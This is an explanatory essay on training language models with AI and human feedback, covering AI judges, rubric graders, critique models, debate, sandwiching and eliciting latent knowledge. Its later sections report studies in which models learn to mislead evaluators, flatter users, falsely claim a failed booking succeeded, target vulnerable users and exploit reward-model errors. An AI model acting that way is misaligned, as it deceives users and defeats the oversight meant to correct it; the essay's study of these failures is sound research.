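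Both approaches used the same prompts. For AI feedback, a model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's choices between answers to the rest. For imitation, a model learned from GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. GPT-4 also judged the final results, which should have favoured models trained on its choices.

AI feedback improved most models by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well for every model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and did the judging, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

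Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The weak generator's answers are mostly around the 40th percentile, and the strong teacher's are around the 80th. Even a perfect judge can only choose among the answers it sees, so training on the judge's choices improves the weak generator but leaves it well below the teacher. Training the generator to copy the teacher gives it good answers straight away.

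Copying may also take less computation, because a language model has to process both answers before comparing them, which can be more work than writing its own answer.

This objection applies to part of the evidence for RLAIF. The judge in Google's main comparison was much larger than the generator, and the researchers didn't test whether imitating the judge's own summaries would have worked as well. But it can't explain the gain on helpful dialogue when the judge and the untrained generator were the same model. It also matters less to a company training the most capable model available, which has no better model to copy. Sharma and colleagues themselves think AI feedback could still be effective if the generator sometimes writes excellent answers and the judge reliably recognises them.

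### What laboratories do now

AI judges can choose between two answers, but they are now also used as rubric graders, which score an answer against a written list of criteria. Lambert describes how rewards based on these scores extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

A rubric for the Solar Impulse summaries might give three points for explaining that bad weather has delayed the plane, two for saying that it is in Chongqing and one for using original wording. Answer A would get all six points. Answer C, which wrongly puts the plane in Abu Dhabi, would still get four if it mentioned the weather. Answer D, which is accurate but mostly about the pilots, might get only one. The grader would have applied the rubric correctly, yet the false summary would score higher than the accurate one. Deducting four points for any false statement would fix this, but the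 rubric's author would have to anticipate the problem.

OpenAI uses AI graders to train its models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a response to an OpenAI report, describes them as language models that read transcripts and produce scores that help determine the reward. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports good results from using a trained judge's verdicts to train its developers' internal models.

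Even if an AI grader scores every answer in training, people at these companies may still write its rubrics, check its scores and compare the finished models. The evidence for models that reward themselves comes mainly from research experiments such as Meta's, and we can only guess whether leading products depend on the same method. The 2025 judge's developers were still working out how models could keep improving by rewarding themselves.

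Developers who use AI graders also have to decide what the graders should be allowed to read. According to OpenAI's system card, reasoning models such as o3 are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that this text can reveal an intention to misbehave that does not show up in the final answer. If a grader penalised such thoughts, the model might learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway.

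OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought in training, but this separation can fail by accident. A report that Redwood Research reviewed disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during some of the training for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis.

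## The case for humans who judge with AI help

AI can also help people judge instead of replacing them. A helper model looks for flaws in an answer, checks its facts or argues for and against it, and a person then chooses the winning answer. Supporters hope that human judgement will keep up as the models that write the answers improve, because the helper models will improve too. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their human supervisors.

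### What the approach assumes

This approach assumes that checking an answer with help is easier than producing it, and that the helper's claims are easier to check than the whole answer. In the Solar Impulse example, answer C puts the plane in Abu Dhabi. A helper can quote the sentence in the article that mentions Chongqing, and the evaluator can confirm the mistake in seconds. Similarly, a programmer can usually confirm a bug more easily than find one.

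The assumption is doubtful for some tasks. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* gives the example of asking how to solve climate change. An evaluator might need answers to complex economic questions, which could depend on predictions about the climate, so the helper's claims would be no easier to check than the answer itself. Where people's tastes differ, every answer may draw criticism from someone. A model may also detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why.

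### Written critiques

In that 2022 paper, OpenAI researchers trained language models to write critiques by imitating human ones. They then asked evaluators to find as many flaws as possible in summaries of stories and articles. Some evaluators worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the model. The assisted group found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Among summaries that the model itself had written, evaluators found a flaw in 54% without help and 78% with it. Their average rating was 5.6 out of 7 without help and 4.9 with it.

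The evaluators might have accepted bad criticism. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. Evaluators found that flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers of these summaries considered 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted group's, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the others. But the task took people at most about ten minutes, so the experiment didn't test answers that people can hardly judge.

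McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, reviewing computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, with the usual reward model and reinforcement learning, but collected the human comparisons differently. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. They then compared several critiques of the altered code, knowing which bugs a good critique should mention.

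CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false alarms, so the researchers generated many critiques and chose among them with the formula

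score = predicted reward + λ · number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique's score is its predicted reward plus λ for each passage it covers. One critique covers three passages and has a predicted reward of 2.0, while another covers six and has a reward of 1.4. With λ = 0.1, they score 2.3 and 2.0, so the shorter critique ranks higher. With λ = 0.3, they score 2.9 and 3.2, so the longer one does. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training a generator. People who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer false alarms and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone.

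CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one person had already rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, another person checked the answer with the help of the critique, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The experiment also did not test whether better reviews lead to a better generator, because the researchers considered it too expensive to train one generator with assisted judgements and another without.

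### Detecting flaws and explaining them

A model that can detect a flaw but not explain it may be a good judge, but it can't show a human evaluator what to check. The 2022 researchers measured the gap between detecting and explaining flaws by comparing two ways of choosing between two answers. In the first, the model picked the answer it considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, it wrote a critique of each answer, and the answer with the less serious valid criticism won. If the first method picks better answers, the model is detecting problems that its critiques don't mention.

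This happened with summaries and with a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques worked better with addition and reading comprehension questions. Larger models wrote better critiques of summaries, but they also got better at detecting flaws, so the gap between the two abilities stayed about the same. Part of the gap may come from superficial clues. A model might learn that a certain writing style often goes with flawed answers, in which case it has no specific criticism to give.

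Later studies of related abilities have mixed results. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested whether models point out false assumptions in a question. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in only 4.0% of cases without a reminder, but in 74.2% when told to check for errors. Some failures to mention flaws therefore come from not checking, which is easy to fix in a helper whose whole job is to check. *Tampered ML* (2026) found a more basic problem, since a model cannot explain a flaw to a human judge if it misses the flaw entirely. Frontier models compared two designs for a machine learning experiment that differed by one planted flaw, and they often failed to choose the sound one. They favoured specific detail and conventional practice even where these contained the flaw.

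The gap is also easy to miss. *RealCritic* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark that counted a critique as good whenever its verdict on the answer was correct, even though a critic can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. These studies don't repeat the 2022 comparison, so it's still uncertain whether the gap has closed in current models.

### Debate before a judge

A critique gives the evaluator only one side of the argument. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which one wins. Each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If one recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the first can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second can reply that an express service takes two weeks, a claim the judge can check.

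The hope is that debaters who disagree about a long argument will narrow their dispute to a single simple claim. If the argument has 1,024 steps and each exchange halves the disputed part, ten exchanges isolate one step. This can fail if a dishonest debater builds an argument so tangled that nobody can locate the error.

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, so OpenAI tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. With random pixels, it identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When an honest and a dishonest debater each declared a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. OpenAI acknowledged that people might judge even simple disputes poorly, either because they can't follow them or because they believe what they want to.

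In 2024, two groups tested debate between language models. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found smaller benefits, or none, when weak AI judges could see all the material. Debaters may therefore have helped mainly by quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

Newer experiments with people are more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after AI help. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser arguing for one side lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared human and AI judges on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped people correct their judgements but did not help the weaker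 models. This result supports keeping a person as the judge, although ten discoveries are a small sample.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a judge that saw only the solver's defence. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions.

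Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked much less itself after hearing the critic. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. For tasks like these, a written critique may be as useful as a full debate, and cheaper.

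### Scoring assisted non-experts against experts

To find out whether AI help works, researchers need to know the right answer even though the evaluator doesn't. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed choosing tasks on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts work with the model, and the experts only score the result. Researchers call this sandwiching because the model's ability is between the two groups'.

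Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions whose answers they already had. One set, MMLU, covers specialised school, university and professional subjects. The other, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to study. Participants could chat freely with an AI assistant.

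| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with AI | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with AI, combined answer | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with AI beat both people alone and AI alone, but not the experts. Participants got better results by making the AI's claims easier to check. For the stories, they asked the AI for a quotation containing the answer. For the exam questions, they asked about each option in a separate conversation, which could reveal inconsistencies.

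The study was small, with 100 questions per condition and five participants for each task. The researchers excluded one of the five, who, working alone, did far better than the others and beat the AI. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, feedback that real evaluators of difficult answers wouldn't have.

Current models do well on broad knowledge questions without human help, so this version of the test no longer suits them. Elasky and colleagues' experiment partly replaces it, using a weaker model in place of the non-expert and a program in place of the expert, but it works only where a program can check the solution. If models overtake the experts too, no person will be able to score the result.

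### Ranking models by disputed claims

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to compare models when people can no longer mark whole answers. The method counts an answer as correct if no other model can convincingly show it is wrong. People judge only specific claims, such as whether a counterexample disproves one step of a proof.

Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, each wrote one question with an answer in each of 44 areas of mathematics. A question counted only if no other model could find a fault in it or in its author's answer. The other seven models then tried to answer it, giving 2,464 attempts. For each attempt, the question's author either accepted the answer or named an error. The two models could debate the complaint for up to five turns each, and the remaining models voted on it. A unanimous vote was final, and people decided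 the cases without one.

The results feed into a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(answer survives) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β − α − δ)))

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the author's skill at writing hard questions and finding errors, and δ is the extra difficulty of the particular question. The resulting ranking correlated strongly with scores on ordinary mathematics competitions (about 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

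The method used very little human judgement. In the main experiment, the AI panel unanimously upheld 566 complaints about answers and rejected 10, leaving 44 for people to decide. People also decided 17 complaints about the questions or their authors' answers, for a total of 61. Including preliminary work, they decided 186 complaints, which took about 90 hours. When Marro and colleagues replaced the people with AI models, even GPT-3.5 produced almost the same rankings, perhaps partly because people had decided so few of the disputes.

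Another result supports the assumption that checking is easier than producing. With the stronger model GPT-5.4 as the reference, GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of questions correctly but gave the right verdict on 95.3% of critiques. This result depends on GPT-5.4 being right.

An answer that survives can still be wrong. GPT-5.4 compared pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 4.2% contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The figure was at most 0.4% for the four strongest models. This check misses errors that both answers share. The rules also reject a complaint about a flawed answer if the critic names the wrong flaw, so a model that can detect errors but not explain them lets wrong answers pass.

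The method suits mathematics and programming, where a short piece of evidence can often prove an error. Marro and colleagues warn against extending it to subjects such as ethics, creative writing or policy, where such evidence may not exist. People also never see complaints on which all the AI judges agree, so humans have the final word only on disputes the models can't settle.

### When the helper sways the judge

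The main objection to AI help is that a person may accept the helper's opinion instead of checking it, so that the AI in effect makes the decision. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in Khan and colleagues' experiments, when a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, stronger advisers won more agreement and judges became less accurate. In the COVID-19 study, among people who started with mainstream beliefs, a single adviser lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%.

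Help can also make people too confident. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, some participants accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When the assisted participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY.

Relying too much on a good critic can cancel its benefit. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain a serious error. An evaluator working alone catches 8 of these and rejects no sound answers, so 12 verdicts are wrong. A critic flags 16 of the flawed answers, but also 20 sound ones. If the evaluator accepts every flag, 4 flawed answers pass and 20 sound ones fail, so 24 verdicts are wrong. If the evaluator checks the flags, keeps the 16 correct ones and dismisses 16 of the 20 false alarms, 8 verdicts are wrong.

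Accepting a flawed answer may do more harm in training than rejecting a good one. Elasky and colleagues argue that the first reinforces flawed reasoning, while the second only withholds a reward. If so, even relying on the critic without checking it might help, since it cuts the number of accepted errors from 12 to 4. But this works only if the critic's false alarms are fairly random. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic could introduce new, consistent biases, which training would reinforce.

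Developers can design AI help so that evaluators are more likely to check it. Evaluators could record their own verdict before seeing the AI's, because Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when the AI presented its answer before the person had tried the problem. The AI can also quote the passage it is criticising. Quoting is less useful for catching omissions, which people in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) noticed less reliably than contradictions or invented facts when they read an AI's reasoning about moral questions.

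Another risk is that a helper trained on human approval may learn to write persuasive critiques rather than correct ones. Planted bugs gave CriticGPT's raters some protection, since the raters knew of at least one real error in the code. Developers can also use planted errors to test whether evaluators judge better with a helper than without one. However, McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differ considerably from models' natural mistakes, so a helper that passes such a test may still mislead people about real answers.

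## Whether winning approval makes answers better

Like a helper model, a generator trained on human approval is rewarded for being persuasive rather than correct. In the invented example of plain, good and persuasive answers, approval kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Whether this happens in practice depends on how often evaluators reward wrong answers and how easily a generator can learn which ones they reward. Researchers disagree about both, and the best-known experiment with human evaluators has serious problems.

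### Predicting the evaluator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose video people would like best. A sequence too complicated for people to follow might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system must have represented the theft somehow, or it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show. People would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there.

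To train the system to answer, people label simple cases where they are sure what happened. Two ways of answering would do equally well on these cases. A "direct translator" puts into words what the system has worked out about the room. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. When the video misleads people, the two give different answers, and the human simulator is wrong.

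If all the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator tie, but if some are wrong, training favours the simulator. Suppose people label 100 cases and make 5 mistakes. The direct translator matches 95 labels and the human simulator matches all 100.

The Alignment Research Center, which had published this work, offered prizes in early 2022 for training methods that would produce the translator. Its *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but also a counterexample to every main type of proposal. Some proposals rewarded answers that vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever two videos look the same. But a simulator could also vary its answers by picking at random among the events a person would consider possible. The center deliberately set a high standard by accepting any conceivable counterexample,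 so the results don't show how often real training would produce a simulator. The 2021 report considers it plausible that direct translation is the most natural way to answer.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) makes a similar argument about a powerful model that learns many tasks from human feedback. If the model can work out which actions would earn the most reward, training will push it to take them, whatever its motives. She argues that in almost any complex task, the model could earn slightly more reward by telling evaluators what they want to hear or covering up small flaws.

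Critics replied that honest work is often the easiest way to be rewarded. They argued that the habits a model forms early in training, as it learns what people want, keep earning high rewards later, so there is little pressure to replace them. Cotra accepts that better evaluation would narrow the gap between an honest model's reward and the highest possible reward, but she expects some gap to remain.

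Both sides could be right about different stages of training. If a generator answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, it can gain far more by learning the subject than by learning the evaluators' 5 mistakes. Once it knows all 100 answers, only the mistakes are left to learn. The kind of mistake also matters. A generator can't predict random slips, but it can learn that evaluators consistently trust confident answers.

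Researchers have deliberately trained a language model to predict what its evaluator will reward. They used invented documents to teach it that reward models make 52 particular errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. This shows that a model can learn a general habit of pleasing its evaluator, but not that ordinary training would teach it to.

### Wrong answers that fooled more people

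*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary training with real evaluators on two tasks where the researchers could check the answers independently.

The first task used questions from QuALITY about passages that average roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each question had two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The generator chose an option and argued for it. The second task was to write Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

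The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning with three different rewards. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and another learned from users' choices between two chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

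Thirty-five people judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged answers from before and after training to 250 questions, without knowing which were which. Nobody saw the same question twice, and judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

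Training hardly improved correctness, but approval rose with all three rewards. The last column of the table covers only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
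| Programming: two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training with the first reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. They weren't putting in less effort, since they used the full three minutes to read answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward (558 seconds compared with 540).

The wrong answers had become harder to recognise. Before training, the generator's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence, which included statistics, was more convincing. Its programs became more tangled, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and faulty programs could pass all of those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The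 untrained generator's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but was easier to reject.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs from the model's internal activity. Their method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on these programs.

### What the re-examination found

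Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment. When they ran its code on the reading task, the trained generator chose the same option about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Looking for the reason, they found that the code cut every passage to 482 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

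The reward models had even less information, since they received the question, the two options and the generator's argument but none of the passage. The generator could rarely find out which answer was right and the reward model couldn't check, so there was little to reward except sounding right.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the generator and the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1, because the original couldn't process such long texts. They also had the generator reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

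In another run, the researchers kept the new model and instructions but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the generator learned so little, but it can't be the only reason for the original decline. The new model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, but the researchers lacked the resources to test the two changes separately.

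The re-examination also has large gaps. It retrained a generator in only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have accepted fewer of the new generator's wrong answers. For programming, the researchers found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They didn't retrain a generator on this task, and they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the result.

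The original team replied that the reward models were flawed by design, and that they had neither instructed the generator to deceive people nor rewarded it for doing so. They said that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated evaluators who lack time to check a long text, and that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned neither choice. The judges in the earlier research that the team cited as precedent also couldn't see the whole text, but they had other help, such as debates and a tool that verified quotations.

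The reply is more convincing about the evaluators than about the generator. At 250 words per minute, a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so a person with three minutes can't check much of it either. But developers would normally let the generator read the text it is asked about. Learning the right answer may then be the easier way to earn a reward, as the critics of Cotra's argument expected.

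The human results still hold for these particular generators, whose wrong answers fooled more people after training. They show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the generator often can't either, but they don't show that standard training has this effect, although the paper presented them that way. The programming result is stronger because nobody has overturned it and its generator received most problems in full. Chandna and colleagues accept that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment reveals how much that incentive affects models under standard training.

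### When evaluators reward agreement

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It is a good test of whether winning approval makes answers better because cases are easy to define. The user states a false belief, and the answer either agrees with it or corrects it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out exactly when training on a reward makes agreement more common.

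Their result follows from the formula for repeated selection, which multiplies an answer's original probability by e^(t·r) after t rounds and then rescales. Let s be the share of answers that agree with the false belief at the start. Let M_agree be the average of e^(t·r) over the agreeing answers, and M_correct the average over those that correct it. After t rounds, the share that agrees is

s·M_agree / (s·M_agree + (1 − s)·M_correct)

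This is larger than s exactly when M_agree is larger than M_correct.

Suppose a user asks why Solar Impulse 2 is stuck in Abu Dhabi, when the plane is in Chongqing. At first, 30% of the generator's answers accept the mistake and 70% correct it. If evaluators give every answer that accepts the mistake a reward of 0.5 and every correction 0, the share accepting it rises to 41% after one round and 76% after four. A generator that almost never accepted the mistake at first would change very little in the first few rounds.

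After a little training, the outcome depends on which group has the higher average reward. With more training, a few very popular answers can matter more than the average. Suppose corrections still get 0, while 90% of the agreeing answers get −1 because they sound servile and the other 10% get 1.5 because they are charming. The average reward for agreeing is −0.75, so evaluators seem to prefer corrections. Agreement falls from 30% to 25% in the first round, but rises to 48% in the second and 79% in the third as the charming answers become more common. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after the first round would wrongly conclude that training was reducing it.

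The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction. If the Bradley–Terry model describes evaluators' choices, the average gap equals the average of

log(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correction wins))

over all such pairs. Evaluators can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs without making the average gap positive. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine different corrections 60% of the time each, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time. The nine narrow wins contribute 0.41 each and the heavy loss contributes −4.60, so the average is about −0.09, slightly in favour of correcting the user.

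Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection increased sycophancy on these questions, more so as n grew, and reduced it on the rest.

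Training on approval with the same reward model can therefore make answers to one question better and to another worse. An overall improvement could hide a decline on questions where users are mistaken. The tests used answers written for the purpose, and reward models instead of new human judgements, so the 30% to 40% figure is only a rough guide to how often people reward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is strongest when the person who asks a question also rates the answers. People who share the mistake in the question will think an answer that agrees with it is correct. This is still a conjecture, but it suggests that ratings from ordinary users are riskier than those from hired evaluators, who usually judge answers to other people's questions.

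### Feedback from users and audiences

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company said it had made several changes that seemed harmless separately but may have caused the problem together. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the effect of the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

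Users' approval gave OpenAI no warning of the problem. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the update, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI went with the users. The case shows that a product used by hundreds of millions of people can get worse while its ratings improve. Several things changed at once, so we can't tell from this case how much of the damage came from the ratings.

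Experiments with simulated users tested this kind of feedback more directly. Researchers repeatedly trained a language model on the conversations users rated best and worst. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave better ratings when they believed the booking had worked, and the model learned to claim that it had.

The model also learned to manipulate only vulnerable users, even when they made up about 2% of the total, and to behave normally with the rest. Spot checks can miss this, since a developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. But the researchers designed the simulated users so that manipulation would work on some of them, and real users may be more or less easily fooled.

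*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for audiences simulated by other language models. The simulated audience members explained their thoughts and chose between the messages. One method trained the model only on the winning messages. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict what audience members would think of each message. Text feedback is the most literal form of evaluator prediction, and it uses evaluators' stated reasons, which looked very useful when an AI studied why answers had won.

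Gains in approval came with more deception. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. These are relative increases, so even the largest may have started from a low level. Deception rose even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The results suggest that competition for approval rewards deception, but no real person read the messages, and real audiences might punish false claims more often.

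Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Accurate arguments can also persuade people, so this isn't evidence that AI wins by misleading them. But the results make it less likely that generators would be too unskilled to sway human evaluators.

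### Possible remedies

Giving evaluators more time should help with the reading task. The official answers to its questions came from people without a time limit, so people can find the errors. But longer checks are expensive. The 64,832 comparisons that OpenAI collected for its 2020 summarisation project would take about 3,200 hours at three minutes each and about 21,600 hours at 20 minutes each. Developers could give a random sample of answers the longer check and compare the two sets of verdicts, which would at least show whether quick approval was becoming a worse guide to quality. Extra time is less useful when people lack the knowledge to find an error, and Christiano and colleagues warn that even very careful people may not be able to follow a sufficiently capable system's plans.

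Where an answer key or a program can check the result, developers can reward correctness directly. Wen and colleagues did this in an additional run, and correctness improved. When the resulting generator was wrong, it misled people far less often than generators trained on imitations of human judgement. This is the best evidence that flaws in the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the check has to be thorough. The programming reward was also an automatic check, and the generator learned to write programs that passed its two easy tests and failed others.

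Developers can also wait to ask people for a judgment until they know how an answer turned out. A user may be pleased with the booking assistant at the end of the conversation but won't be after arriving at the station without a ticket. For this to work, most people have to discover the problem before they rate the answer. Suppose the assistant falsely claims to have booked the ticket, and 90% of users approve if they haven't discovered the problem, while none approve if they have. If 40% would approve of an honest admission that the booking failed, the false claim still gets more approval unless more than about 56% of users have discovered the problem.

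Some consequences take years to appear, or never reach the person giving the rating. A voter may never learn that a campaign message was false. Other consequences have many causes, so a good result may be weak evidence that the advice was good. A deeper limit is that delayed judgement protects against answers that only look good at first, but not against a system that can also make the consequences look good. In the imaginary diamond example, people judge a video of what happened, and the system wins their approval by controlling what they see.

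For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising on a given question is

λ = (1/t) · log(M_agree / M_correct)

or zero if this is negative. In the first Abu Dhabi example, λ is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and knows which beliefs are false. The researchers warn that agreement is often implicit, and that a generator trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

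### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Nobody has yet repeated the human part of the reading experiment with a generator and a reward model that both have access to the whole passage. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of misaligned behaviour need better evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Fluri, who worked on the re-examination, co-wrote the paper.

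A better test would train three copies of the same generator, all with access to the full passages. The first would learn from a reward model trained on the verdicts of people who had three minutes per answer, the second from one trained on the verdicts of people with unlimited time, and the third from the answer key. New evaluators with three minutes per answer would then judge all three copies and the original generator on new questions. The researchers would measure correctness and how often evaluators accept wrong answers at several points in training, since harm may appear only after the generator can no longer gain approval by becoming more accurate.

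The comparison should use questions that all four versions get wrong. When training improves correctness, the remaining wrong answers are mostly to hard questions, and evaluators may accept more of them simply because the questions are hard. With about 400 such questions, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 45% to 55%. If all four versions were wrong on a fifth of the questions, the study would need 2,000 questions and about 100 hours of judging per version. That is large but not unrealistic, since Wen and colleagues used 150 hours of human evaluation in total. The corrected training runs each took about three days on eight processors.

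The critics would be right about this kind of training if the copy trained on quick verdicts became more accurate and its wrong answers fooled no more people than those of the copy trained on the answer key. If its wrong answers fooled more people, training on approval would have taught it to mislead even though it could have learned to answer correctly. Comparing it with the copy trained on unhurried verdicts would then show how much of the harm came from haste. A clear result for a small model on reading questions might not hold for much more capable models, so researchers would need to repeat the test as models improve.

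## Whether stated reasons explain a preference

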